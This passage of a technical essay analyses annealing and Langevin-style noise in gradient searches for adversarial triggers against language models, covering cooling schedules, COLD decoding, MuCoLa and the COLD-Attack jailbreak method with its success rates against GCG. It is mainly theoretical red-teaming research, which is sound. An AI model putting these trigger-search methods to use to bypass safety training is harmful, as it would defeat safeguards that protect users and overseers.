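$$e^{-2/T_k} = e^{-\log(1+k)} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

The chance that a search starting at the first trigger has not climbed in $n$ steps is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$, which tends to zero. Half of the climbs end with a fall back to the first trigger, but the search can keep trying until it reaches the best one. Leaving the best trigger requires a climb of height 3, which has a chance of only $(1+k)^{-3/2}$ at step $k$. These chances have a finite sum, so the search eventually stays at the best trigger permanently.

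With $c = 1$, the chance of the first climb at step $k$ is $1/(1+k)^2$. The chance of never climbing, however long the run lasts, is then

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1+k)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Half of all searches that start at the first trigger stay there forever.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the threshold more generally. Under the logarithmic schedule, the search spends roughly $e^{c/T}$ steps near temperature $T$, and it needs roughly $e^{d/T}$ steps to settle into the Gibbs distribution at that temperature. If $c$ is larger than $d$, the search has time to settle many times over at each low temperature, but if $c$ is smaller, it has only a vanishing fraction of the steps it needs.

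The theory requires extremely slow cooling. With $c = 2$, the temperature reaches 0.1 when $\log(1+k) = 20$, after about $5 \times 10^8$ steps. After 500 steps it is about 0.32. In the three-trigger example, this temperature is low enough to be useful, because the Gibbs distribution at 0.32 gives the first trigger only about 4% of the weight of the best one.

A real trigger has far more neighbours, and their number matters as much as their losses. Suppose the best 15-token trigger has a loss of 0 and all its 479,985 neighbours have a loss of 3. At $T = 0.32$, each neighbour has about 1/11,200 of the best trigger's weight, but together they have about 43 times its weight. A search that followed the Gibbs distribution would therefore spend most of its time one swap away from the best trigger. The neighbours' combined weight falls to that of the best trigger only at $T \approx 0.23$.

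### Noisy gradient descent with a falling temperature

Chiang, Hwang and Sheu proved the counterpart for Langevin dynamics in 1987, working in the continuous-time limit, where steps become infinitely small. They showed that the search converges to the global minima if the temperature falls as a large enough constant over $\log t$. Later work identified how large the constant must be. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (Tang and Zhou, 2021) gives the threshold as the critical depth $E_*$, the largest barrier that separates any other local minimum from the global one. With $T(t) = E/\log t$, the search converges if $E > E_*$, but if $E < E_*$ the probability of failure does not shrink to zero.

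Tang and Zhou also bound how quickly the chance of failure falls. Apart from an arbitrarily small correction in the exponent, the probability that the loss is still more than $\delta$ above its minimum at time $t$ is at most

$$C\, t^{-\min\left(\frac{\delta}{E},\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{E_*}{E}\right)\right)}$$

In the tilted double well, $E_* = 1$. For a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, the best choice is $E = 1.2$, where both terms in the minimum equal 1/12. Halving the bound then takes a run $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as long. Tang and Zhou do not know whether this rate is the best possible. Their estimate of the constant $C$ grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the bound depends on dimension as well as on the barrier.

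An actual program takes finite steps, and a shrinking step size makes the cooling slower still. Gelfand and Mitter (1990), in *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in ℝᵈ*, state a theorem of theirs for the recursion

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - a_k\big(\nabla U(x_k) + \xi_k\big) + b_k z_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{A}{k}, \qquad b_k^2 = \frac{B}{k \log\log k}$$

where $\xi_k$ is an error in the gradient and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The search converges to the global minima if $B/A$ exceeds a constant that depends on the loss. The loss has to rise suitably far from the origin, and the search must not wander off to infinity. The variance of the gradient errors may even grow, as long as it grows more slowly than $k$ and their average tends to zero. Small-minibatch noise would therefore not spoil the guarantee.

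The double logarithm comes from the step size. With steps of size $A/k$, the elapsed time $t$ after $k$ steps is about $A \log k$, so a temperature that falls as $1/\log t$ in time falls as $1/\log\log k$ in the number of steps. With $A = 1$ and $T(t) = 2/\log t$, the temperature reaches 0.1 at time $e^{20}$, which takes $e^{e^{20}}$ steps, a number with about 210 million digits. Tang and Zhou's version allows larger steps, of size $k^{-\theta}$ with $\theta$ above $1/2$. With $\theta = 0.6$, reaching the same temperature takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ steps.

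In *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, Gelfand and Mitter study the same kind of recursion on a bounded region. That case suits soft tokens, because a search can confine their vectors instead of relying on the loss to rise far from the origin. In their 1990 paper, they also prove that a Metropolis search with Gaussian proposals converges, by rewriting it as a noisy gradient recursion. On average, accepting and rejecting small random moves pushes the search downhill much as a gradient does.

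### Bounds for a fixed temperature

Convergence theorems for cooling schedules describe the limit of infinitely long runs. Researchers who want explicit bounds for finite runs have mostly kept the temperature $T$ fixed. Raginsky and colleagues bound the excess loss by an error from not yet having reached the Gibbs distribution, plus an error of order $dT\log(1/T)$ that remains after reaching it, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Their bound on a trained network's loss on new data has another term, which a search on one fixed prompt doesn't need. The time to reach the Gibbs distribution depends on the spectral gap, which is the rate at which the influence of the starting point decays.

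Their general estimate for the inverse of the spectral gap grows exponentially in $1/T + d$. They estimate that bringing the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum takes a number of steps that scales like $e^{d + 1/\varepsilon}$, and they call the estimate very conservative. The exponential in $1/T$ comes from real barriers, but the exponential in $d$ might disappear for losses with helpful structure. For example, they smooth the loss in a particular way and obtain a bound on the gap that does not depend on $d$.

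Later work has improved the other factors. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) gives step counts that grow more slowly with the required accuracy, but a spectral gap still stands in the denominator. The most recent result is by Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, who need about

$$\frac{d\, C_{\mathrm{LS}}^2}{T^2\varepsilon^2}$$

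steps, up to logarithmic factors. The log-Sobolev constant $C_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is large when the dynamics settles slowly. It may grow exponentially in both $1/T$ and $d$, so replacing its cube by its square, as Naldi and colleagues do, is a large saving. They extend the analysis to searches that estimate the gradient from loss values alone.

Even if $C_{\mathrm{LS}}$ depended on the barrier alone, dimension would still have an exponential effect through the temperature. Naldi and colleagues set $T$ to roughly $\varepsilon/d$ to keep the excess loss from the noise small. For the earlier example of twenty soft tokens, this gives $T \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, at which crossing a barrier of height 1 would take on the order of $e^{410{,}000}$ time units. Annealing avoids this wait because the search crosses barriers while the temperature is still high.

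No method scales well with dimension on every loss. Naldi and colleagues recall that if all we know about a loss in $d$ dimensions is a limit $L on its slope, finding its minimum to within $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ evaluations. Better bounds require assumptions about the particular loss, and none of these works tests its assumptions on a language model's loss.

Two results support changing the temperature or the distribution during a run, although neither concerns finding a global minimum behind a barrier. In *Simulated Annealing for Convex Optimization*, Kalai and Vempala proved that annealing was faster than the best algorithm then known for their problem by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Convex problems have no bad local minima, so this gain does not come from escaping them.

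Guo, Tao and Chen (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-log-concave Sampling*, gave the first finite-time bound for a Langevin method that moves gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one with many peaks. The method gets within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ of its target after about

$$\frac{d\,\beta^2\mathcal{A}^2}{\varepsilon^6}$$

gradient evaluations. Here $\beta$ is a bound on the curvature of the target's negative log-density, and $\mathcal{A}$, the action, measures the length of the path between the two distributions. For a Gibbs distribution, $\beta$ grows only as $1/T$, so the difficulty of a high barrier has to appear in $\mathcal{A}$. The target is a whole distribution, and a search for one good trigger may need much less.

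### What geometric, polynomial and cosine schedules give up

Searches limited to hundreds or thousands of steps use faster schedules. Geometric cooling multiplies the temperature by the same factor at every step. Polynomial cooling divides the starting temperature by a power of the step number. Cosine cooling lowers the temperature along half a cosine wave from its starting value to its final one, so the temperature falls slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle.

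The sum in Hajek's condition also gives a way to compare schedules over a finite run. For the three triggers with losses 1, 3 and 0, the sum of $e^{-2/T_k}$ over 500 steps is the expected number of climbs for a search that keeps returning to the first trigger. The logarithmic schedule below uses $c = 2$. The other three start at a temperature of 1, and the polynomial one uses the exponent 0.55.

| Schedule | $T$ at step 1 | $T$ at step 250 | $T$ at step 500 | Expected climbs |
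|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 5.8 |
| Geometric | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5.4 |
| Polynomial | 1 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 23 |

The geometric schedule allows almost as many climbs as the logarithmic one and ends at a temperature 32 times lower. The cosine schedule allows the most because it stays warm longest, but its temperature is below 0.1 for only about the last fifth of the run, compared with half under geometric cooling. That leaves less time to choose between good triggers whose losses differ only slightly. The polynomial schedule cools so quickly at the start that about three in four searches never leave the first trigger.

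None of the three faster schedules guarantees that a search will eventually succeed if it continues. Under geometric or polynomial cooling, the sum in Hajek's condition is finite, so a search can stay trapped in a local minimum forever. A cosine schedule ends at a fixed step, and if its final temperature is zero, a search that continues at that temperature can make no more uphill moves.

Stretching a geometric or cosine schedule from 500 to 1,000 steps, with the same starting and final temperatures, doubles the expected number of climbs. The extra steps add only 0.7 of a climb under the logarithmic schedule and practically none under the polynomial one. Catoni's 1992 work gives theoretical support for fitting the schedule to the run, showing that when the number of steps is known, a suitable exponential schedule brings the chance of failure close to the best achievable rate.

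These comparisons depend on a good match between the starting temperature and the barrier. If the barrier is 5 instead of 2, the expected number of climbs under the same geometric schedule falls from 5.4 to 0.13. Someone searching for adversarial text does not know the barriers in advance, so they have to guess the starting temperature or tune it.

### Decaying noise in network training

The exponent 0.55 comes from *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, in which Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues trained several kinds of network with and without decaying gradient noise. They trained one of these, a plain network with 20 hidden layers, 40 times per condition to classify handwritten digits. The others learned to answer questions about tables, follow pointers through a linked list, or multiply binary numbers.

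| Task | Runs | Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple random starting weights | 40 | Average accuracy | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| Digits, all starting weights zero | 40 | Average accuracy | 10.1% | 49.7% |
| Digits, carefully scaled starting weights | 40 | Average accuracy | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Questions about one-column tables | 216 | Perfect runs | 1 | 9 |
| Linked list | 300 | Perfect runs | 1.3% | 11.3% |
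| Binary multiplication | 7,290 | Runs with under 1% error | 28 | 58 |

Noise helped most where training started badly or often failed. It made no difference to the deep digit network when the starting weights were well chosen, and it did not help a similar network with five layers. On tables that contained text, noise raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.8%, but combining it with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 97.3%. For one question-answering network, a fixed noise level also worked once Neelakantan and colleagues had tuned it, so the noise did not have to decay.

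The digit experiments suggest that noise helps for reasons other than escaping local minima, although Neelakantan and colleagues suspect that it helps complex networks because these have many of them. With the larger of their two learning rates, 0.1, and an initial noise variance of 0.01, the added noise starts at a temperature of $0.1 \times 0.01/2 = 0.0005$. Crossing a barrier of only 0.01 would then take about $e^{20}$ time units, apart from the factor in front of the exponential. The largest gain came when all weights started at zero, where the gradient gives almost no direction in which to move. A little noise is enough to leave such a point, as it is to leave a saddle.

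The figures for perfect runs also let us compare adding noise with running more trials without it. On binary multiplication, noise roughly doubled the number of perfect runs, so twice as many trials without noise should have produced about the same number. On the linked list, matching the noisy runs would have taken almost nine times as many trials.

### When a good trigger is enough

Practitioners can fairly reply that they do not need the global optimum. To test a model, they need only a trigger that works, so they can stop searching as soon as they find one. The search can also save the best trigger found so far, in which case its final position does not matter.

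Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis show that theory no longer favours annealing when a search is judged by whether it has ever visited a global optimum. For logarithmic cooling with a large enough constant, the chance that it has not done so in $t$ steps is at most $A/t^a$, for some positive constants $A$ and $a$. At any fixed temperature, even an infinite one that makes the search a random walk, the chance is at most $Be^{-bt}$, with $B$ and $b$ also positive, which is eventually far smaller. They do not recommend random walks, but point out that the constants are often larger than the number of possible states, so neither bound shows annealing to be better than trying every state.

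Accepting a good trigger, rather than requiring the best one, makes the problem easier. Then the only barriers that matter are those between an unacceptable trigger and any acceptable one, and raising the acceptable loss can lower these barriers but never raise them. In the three-trigger example, the barrier disappears if a loss of 1 is acceptable.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also describe an example by Hajek in which random acceptance is much better than repeated restarts. The search has to solve $N$ independent small problems at once. Suppose each is a copy of the three triggers with losses 1, 3 and 0, and the total loss is the sum. A downhill search from a random start solves any one copy with probability 2/3. With 100 copies, it solves all of them about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ restarts.

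A Metropolis search at a fixed temperature can solve the copies separately, because a climb in one does not undo the others. At $T = 1/\log N$, or about 0.22, each copy is wrong about 1% of the time, so all 100 are right in more than a third of the steps. At this temperature, a climb of height 2 succeeds once in $e^{2/T} = N^2 = 10{,}000$ attempts. Since the search works on one copy at a time, it should need a few million steps in all.

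The tokens of a trigger affect each other, often strongly, so this example is more favourable than real text. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis hoped the result would hold under weak coupling but knew of no proof. They also report that annealing, with any schedule, cannot pair up as many connected points in a network as possible (the general maximum matching problem) in an expected time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Other algorithms solve this problem efficiently.

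Results on hard discrete problems have been mixed too. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise a large study by Johnson and colleagues, who used geometric cooling. When they divided networks into two parts, annealing found solutions at best about 5% better than those of traditional algorithms with the same computing time, and on some structured networks it did worse. On the travelling-salesman problem, annealing consistently beat repeated downhill searches that exchange two or three links of the route at a time. It consistently lost to the Lin-Kernighan algorithm, which decides at each step how many links to exchange, so a better choice of moves helped more on that problem than accepting uphill moves did.

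## Gaussian noise on embeddings and logits, and the return to tokens

Researchers first applied Langevin dynamics to relaxed text for controlled text generation, where the goal is ordinary text that meets conditions such as containing given words. They call the loss an energy and present their methods as ways to draw varied samples from the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1, rather than to find a minimum.

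### COLD decoding

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck et al., 2022) applied Langevin dynamics to logits. Each position in the text has one logit, a real number, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model's input is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If one logit is far above the rest, the average is practically that token's embedding. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token text needs 640,000 logits, whereas 20 soft tokens, each a vector of length 4,096, need 81,920 numbers.

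The energy is a weighted sum of terms chosen for the task. A fluency term compares the probabilities at each position with those the language model predicts from the preceding positions. A second term is the token-forcing loss for a fixed text that has to come next, and a third rewards overlap with keywords or a reference text. In one task, COLD writes a sentence that links the opening of a story to its ending, with the ending as the token-forcing target.

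COLD runs for 2,000 steps with a fixed step size of 0.1 and adds noise directly to the logits. The standard deviation of the noise falls in five stages. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, later adapted the method to jailbreaks, with the same noise levels but different switching points. For noise added after the gradient step, the temperature is $\sigma^2/(2h)$, which gives the following values:

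| Standard deviation of the noise | Implied temperature | Steps in COLD | Steps in COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 450 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 500 | 500 |

To sample at a temperature of 1 with this step size, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.45 throughout. Qin and colleagues write that the procedure converges to the intended distribution as the noise goes to zero, which is true if the step size shrinks with the noise so that the temperature stays at 1. With a fixed step size, the temperature falls by a factor of 10,000, and the final stage strongly favours the lowest energy. COLD is therefore closer to simulated annealing than to sampling.

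In the first 50 steps, noise alone would typically move each logit by 7.1, while the fluency terms in the story task can directly move it by at most 2.5. The first stage probably erases much of the starting text, which may be why Qin and colleagues found that the choice of starting point had little influence.

COLD returns to tokens only once, at the end. At each position, from left to right, the language model lists the $k$ most likely next tokens given the text chosen so far, and COLD takes the one with the highest logit. Qin and colleagues used $k = 2$ for the story task and $k = 5$ for the others, and in some tasks they added the required keywords to the list. With $k = 2$ and ten tokens, COLD can choose among only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ texts, unless keywords are added. Human raters gave the text 4.38 out of 5 for grammar at $k = 2$ and 3.80 at $k = 100$, so the rounding step accounts for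 much of the fluency.

Raters scored COLD's linking sentences at 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient-based method and 2.70 for a model that did not use the ending. In a task that required including given words, COLD covered 94.5% of them. A specialised search method covered 91.0% but produced more fluent text.

None of these results shows what the noise contributed. Qin and colleagues tested removing individual energy terms and changing $k$, but did not vary the noise. In two of the tasks, they also generated 16 or 32 samples per case and kept the best. All the samples start from the same text and differ because of the noise, so the noise could improve the results just by supplying more candidates, even if no run crossed a barrier. The right comparison would be noiseless runs from several starting texts.

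### COLD-Attack

Guo and colleagues kept COLD's variable and rounding step. The main term of their energy is the token-forcing loss for the opening of a compliant reply, and other terms keep the trigger fluent or close in meaning to an original request. Guo and colleagues say they use large initial noise because it helps samples jump out of local optima.

How well the noise can carry the search over barriers depends on the weights in the energy as well as on the noise schedule. The token-forcing term has a weight of about 0.48 in COLD's story task and 100 in COLD-Attack. Multiplying a loss by 100 makes its barriers 100 times higher, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100. At the noisiest stage, the temperature relative to the unweighted token-forcing loss is therefore about 10 in COLD but only 0.05 in COLD-Attack. At 0.05, the search would practically never climb a barrier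 of height 1.

This calculation uses the update as published and assumes small steps. A large step can jump over a narrow barrier, and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient, would cancel much of the effect of the weights. Still, the same five noise levels can have very different effects in two programs.

Guo and colleagues tested COLD-Attack on 50 harmful requests and four open models, each with seven billion parameters and now long outdated. GPT-4 judged between 66% and 90% of its attacks successful, compared with between 42% and 92% for GCG. PEZ, which uses no Langevin noise, and GBDA, which relaxes tokens with Gumbel noise, had success rates of at most 22%. COLD-Attack's triggers were much closer to ordinary text than GCG's. Their perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better, was between 25 and 33, while GCG's ranged from 407 to 5,740.

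The comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the methods also differ in their energy, rounding and selection. COLD-Attack produced eight candidates per request, and GPT-4 chose the one that drew the most harmful response, whereas GCG produced only one candidate. If the eight attempts were independent and the selection perfect, a 25% success rate per attempt would give about 90% overall. GCG also stopped as soon as a response contained no listed refusal phrase, which may have lowered its success rate. On the model where GCG scored 42% with GPT-4 as the judge, all of its responses passed the phrase test.

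### MuCoLa and FluentPrompt

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, moved the noise from logits to embeddings. Their method, MuCoLa, keeps one embedding vector per position and returns every vector to the nearest token embedding after each step. With step size $h$ and temperature $T$, the update is

$$x' = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x - h\,\nabla E(x) + \sqrt{2hT}\,z\right)$$

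where $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each vector by the closest row of the embedding matrix. A run starts from random tokens and takes at most 250 steps in most experiments, while the temperature falls gradually towards zero. Kumar and colleagues added the projection because, without it, most of the low-energy solutions in their early tests were garbled text.

They also built the energy differently. Instead of fixing a weight for each condition, they set a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.1. If $f_i(y)$ measures how badly a text $y$ does on condition $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the threshold, the energy is

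$$E(y) = -\log P(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(y) - \epsilon_i\big)$$

Each weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ grows while the text violates its condition and shrinks towards zero once the text satisfies it. The search can therefore escape some local optima without noise. If a text exceeds a threshold by 0.5, its energy rises by 0.5 every time the weight rises by 1. If the search stays at that text long enough, the text may stop being a local optimum. An experiment on the noise in MuCoLa would need to separate the effect of the noise from that of the growing weights.

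FluentPrompt (Shi et al., 2022) also takes noisy gradient steps, projects to the nearest embedding and reduces the noise over the run.

Because PEZ keeps its unrounded vectors, many small moves in the same direction can add up to a change of token. MuCoLa starts each step from the rounded vectors and discards any movement too small to reach a new token. It therefore computes the exact energy of a real text at every step, but each change of token has to happen in a single step.

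### How much noise changes a token

The distances between embeddings determine how much noise such a step needs. Suppose a vector starts at the embedding of its current token, and every other token lies at distance 1. A kick with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate makes a particular other token nearer than the original if it carries the vector more than halfway towards that token. Only the component of the kick along the line between the two embeddings matters. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so the probability is

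$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$. Multiplying by the 31,999 other tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 gives the expected number that become nearer than the original.

| $s$ | Probability for one particular token | Expected number of nearer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 0.1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.009 |
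| 0.125 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.0004 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1,500 |

The chance that the token changes cannot exceed the expected number of nearer tokens. At $s = 0.1$, noise alone therefore changes the token at a given position in at most 0.9% of steps. At $s = 0.05$, it never does in practice.

The expected number overstates how often changes happen at higher noise levels, because noise that moves an embedding closer to one token often moves it closer to many others too. If all 32,000 tokens were also at distance 1 from each other, a position would change in about 0.25% of steps at $s = 0.1$ and about 70% at $s = 0.2$. In a 20-token trigger, that is about one token every 20 steps at $s = 0.1$ and about 14 tokens per step at $s = 0.2$.

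The gradient is supposed to make these changes useful. Suppose it moves the vector 0.1 of the way towards a token that would lower the loss, leaving 0.4 for the noise to cover. At $s = 0.1$, this makes the favoured token 110 times as likely to become nearer than the original, but that chance is still only about 1 in 32,000 per step. At $s = 0.2$, the chance is 2.3%, but the gradient has raised it less than fourfold, and the token competes with about 200 others. Less noise therefore makes the search more selective but changes much rarer.

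The useful range of noise is therefore narrow, and an annealing schedule passes through it quickly. If $s$ falls geometrically by a factor of 100 over 250 steps and passes through the range from 0.2 to 0.1, it spends only about 38 steps there. Before that, the search replaces most tokens at every step, and afterwards the noise has practically no effect.

In ordinary Langevin dynamics, a smaller step size makes the simulation more accurate at the same temperature. But with projection after every step, a smaller step size freezes the search, because the random kicks shrink and cannot accumulate. A method that keeps the unrounded vectors, as PEZ does, avoids this problem. A hundred kicks with a standard deviation of 0.02 add up to a standard deviation of 0.2, unless the gradient pulls the vector back.

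Tokens differ greatly in how close their neighbours are, which the assumption of equal distances leaves out. For a neighbour at distance 0.5, the chance at $s = 0.1$ is 0.6%, about 22,000 times as high as at distance 1. A token with several close neighbours can change often, but mostly to those neighbours. If they are variant spellings of the same word, the loss may hardly change. A more isolated token at another position may stay fixed for the whole run. A single noise level can therefore be too high for some positions and too low for others.

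The calculation also omits how far the vector moves. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with $s = 0.1$ has a length of about 6.4, more than six times the distance between tokens. The original token is still usually the nearest, because almost all of this movement is perpendicular to the lines toward other tokens. Rounding brings the vector back, but a method that evaluates the loss before rounding does so far from any embedding used in training.

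### When good vectors make bad text

Gradient descent can also lead to such places without any noise. Akar measured the consequences with a steering vector for German, a direction that makes a model answer in German when added to its internal activations. Akar searched for a 20-token trigger that would produce the same activations from the input alone, optimising soft tokens with Adam and, separately, discrete tokens with GCG's search. Both used the same loss and 30 English prompts. The strength is the number that multiplies the steering vector when defining the target.

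| Model | Strength | German answers with soft tokens | German answers with discrete tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 97% | 53% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.0 | 93% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.0 | 70% | 97% |

At the lower strength, soft tokens did better on both models. With 30 prompts, the gap on Qwen is four answers. The gap on Gemma is larger but uncertain, because running the discrete search at higher numerical precision raised its rate from 53% to 70%, which Akar considers within the variation between random seeds.

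When Akar replaced each soft token with its nearest vocabulary token, the resulting text produced no German answers. GCG's search found good discrete triggers for many of the same prompts, but rounding the soft solution did not produce them.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a trigger has two positions, each embedding is a single number, and the vocabulary has only two tokens, at 0 and 1. The loss is

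$$L(x, y) = 10\,(x + y - 1.2)^2 + (x - 0.6)^2 + (y - 0.6)^2$$

The continuous minimum is at $x = y = 0.6$, where the loss is 0. Rounding each number separately gives the trigger $(1, 1)$, with a loss of 6.72. Each rounding error is 0.4, but both are positive and the first term penalises their sum. The triggers $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a loss of 0.92, but finding them requires rounding one position up and the other down. In a real trigger, many positions can interact in this way.

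Noise does not fix this. Lowering it brings the search closer to the continuous minimum, which in this example rounds badly, so even a search that anneals perfectly on the relaxed loss can return a poor trigger.

COLD partly limits the problem because its weighted averages stay within the region that the token embeddings span. But its fluency term is lowest when the probabilities at a position match the model's own predictions, which are usually spread over several tokens. If a position is half "Guten" and half "Hallo", the model receives an average that corresponds to neither word, and the search adjusts the other positions to fit that average. Rounding then replaces it with one of the two words. Other methods sharpen the mixtures during the run, so the final rounding changes less.

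At the higher strength, a lower loss did not always give better results either. Soft tokens can match the target activations more closely than discrete ones, but on Qwen they led to fewer German answers because many outputs were empty. Akar suggests that the steering vector was too strong and drove the activations to extreme values. Discrete tokens could not get as close to those values, which seems to have improved their results.

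### Do these methods sample what they claim to?

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that COLD and MuCoLa, for different reasons, do not sample from their stated distribution, which gives each token sequence a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$.

COLD has a problem because its continuous sampler is also affected by the energy between tokens. Suppose a text has one position and two possible tokens, at $-1$ and $1$. Adding $c\,(x^2 - 1)$ to the energy, for any $c$, changes nothing at either token, so the distribution over tokens stays the same. But it changes the energy everywhere else, which changes the distribution that Langevin dynamics follows. The energy between tokens is a by-product of how the network handles inputs that never occur in real text, and nothing ensures that rounding the samples gives the right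 token probabilities.

The continuous distribution does not exist if the total of $e^{-E}$ over all vectors is infinite, and Du and colleagues note that the sampler can then drift without limit. With logits this always happens in one direction, since adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Drift in that direction is harmless because it does not affect the text.

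MuCoLa has a different problem, because it uses only the gradients at token embeddings, which do not determine the energies there. Suppose two tokens lie at the bottoms of two wells, and one well is deeper by 5. The gradient is zero at both tokens, so only noise can move the search, and a move in either direction is equally likely. The search therefore spends half its time at each token at any noise level, although the Gibbs distribution at a temperature of 1 would give the better token a probability of more than 99%. When the noise becomes too weak to move the search, the search is as likely to be stuck at the worse token as at the better one.

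Du and colleagues' third objection concerns a sampler that Amini, one of their co-authors, had published with others earlier that year. The sampler divides embedding space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points nearest to one token. To give every token its correct probability, it needs the Gaussian volume of each cell. Computing these volumes in so many dimensions is infeasible, so the method assumes they are all equal. Du and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for real language models, although it can hold in special cases, such as some models with only two tokens.

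Du and colleagues tested the three methods on one of those special cases, where the correct probabilities can be calculated. The tokens form a ring, each with value $-1$ or $1$, and the energy is lower when neighbours match. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one. MuCoLa's was fairly close for a certain range of step sizes, but was not exact for any. The Voronoi method was exact here because the two cells are symmetrical. They suggest that MuCoLa's closer match may explain why it writes better text than COLD.

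An optimiser searching for one good adversarial trigger arguably does not need to sample correctly. It can measure the loss of each trigger it finds, and a low-loss trigger is equally useful however the search reached it. Correct sampling at a temperature of 1 might even be worse, because the best trigger's many neighbours can have more total probability than the trigger itself. Du and colleagues accept that an incorrect sampler may have biases that help it in practice.

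The reply is sound within its limits, but it leaves no theoretical case for lowering the noise. That case rests on the Gibbs distribution, which MuCoLa does not follow. In the example with two wells, cooling does not make MuCoLa more likely to settle on the better token than on the other. Recording the best text visited would help, because MuCoLa can measure the energy of every text exactly. But the measured energy still would not influence where the search goes next, whereas it does in GCG and under the Metropolis rule.

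Adding a Metropolis-style acceptance step to MuCoLa would in principle correct its distribution. Because its proposals are not symmetric, the step would need the probability of each proposed move and of its reverse. For a projected vector, that is the probability that a Gaussian point lands in a particular Voronoi cell, the same kind of integral that the earlier method could not compute. Du and colleagues avoid the integral by giving every token a score that falls with its distance from the end of the gradient step, then drawing the next token from these scores. In their experiments on text generation, samplers with the correct distribution generally produced more fluent text and met the required conditions better than the earlier methods.

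## Langevin-style sampling directly on tokens

A search can avoid rounding by drawing every new trigger from the valid token sequences. The Metropolis rule works this way, but it proposes swaps without considering the loss and, at a low temperature, rejects nearly all of them. Statisticians have developed proposals that use the loss or its gradient to pick better swaps, and one of these is a direct counterpart of Langevin dynamics.

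### Informed proposals

Zanella (2020) introduced proposals that weight each neighbour by its probability. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation*, give the general form. If $\pi(x)$ is the Gibbs probability of trigger $x$, the search proposes $x'$ with a probability proportional to

$$g\!\left(\frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right) K(x, x')$$

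Here $K$ is symmetric and usually favours nearby triggers, and $g$ can be any function with $g(t) = t\,g(1/t)$. This condition makes $\pi(x)\,g(\pi(x')/\pi(x))$ equal to $\pi(x')\,g(\pi(x)/\pi(x'))$, so the weights for moving between $x$ and $x'$ satisfy detailed balance.

A common choice is $g(t) = \sqrt{t}$, which gives a swap that changes the loss by $\Delta$ a weight of $e^{-\Delta/(2T)}$. At $T = 0.5$, a swap that lowers the loss by 1 gets weight $e$ and the reverse swap gets $e^{-1}$, so their ratio is $e^2$, the same as the ratio of the Gibbs probabilities. Without the 2 in the exponent, the ratio would be $e^4$, which is correct for a temperature of 0.25. The search still has to divide the weights by their total, which differs from trigger to trigger, so exact sampling needs an acceptance step.

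Computing these weights exactly requires measuring the loss of every neighbour. Gibbs with Gradients (Grathwohl and colleagues, 2021) avoids this. According to *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022), the method estimates every difference in loss from one gradient, as GCG does for its shortlist. It then uses the resulting weights to draw a single swap, which it accepts or rejects.

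Xiang and colleagues keep the exact differences in loss, for problems where a gradient does not exist or is a poor guide. Their method computes the loss for every possible token at every position. A 15-token trigger needs 480,000 evaluations per step, and twice as many with an acceptance step, so the method suits only much smaller problems.

### Restricting the Gaussian to tokens

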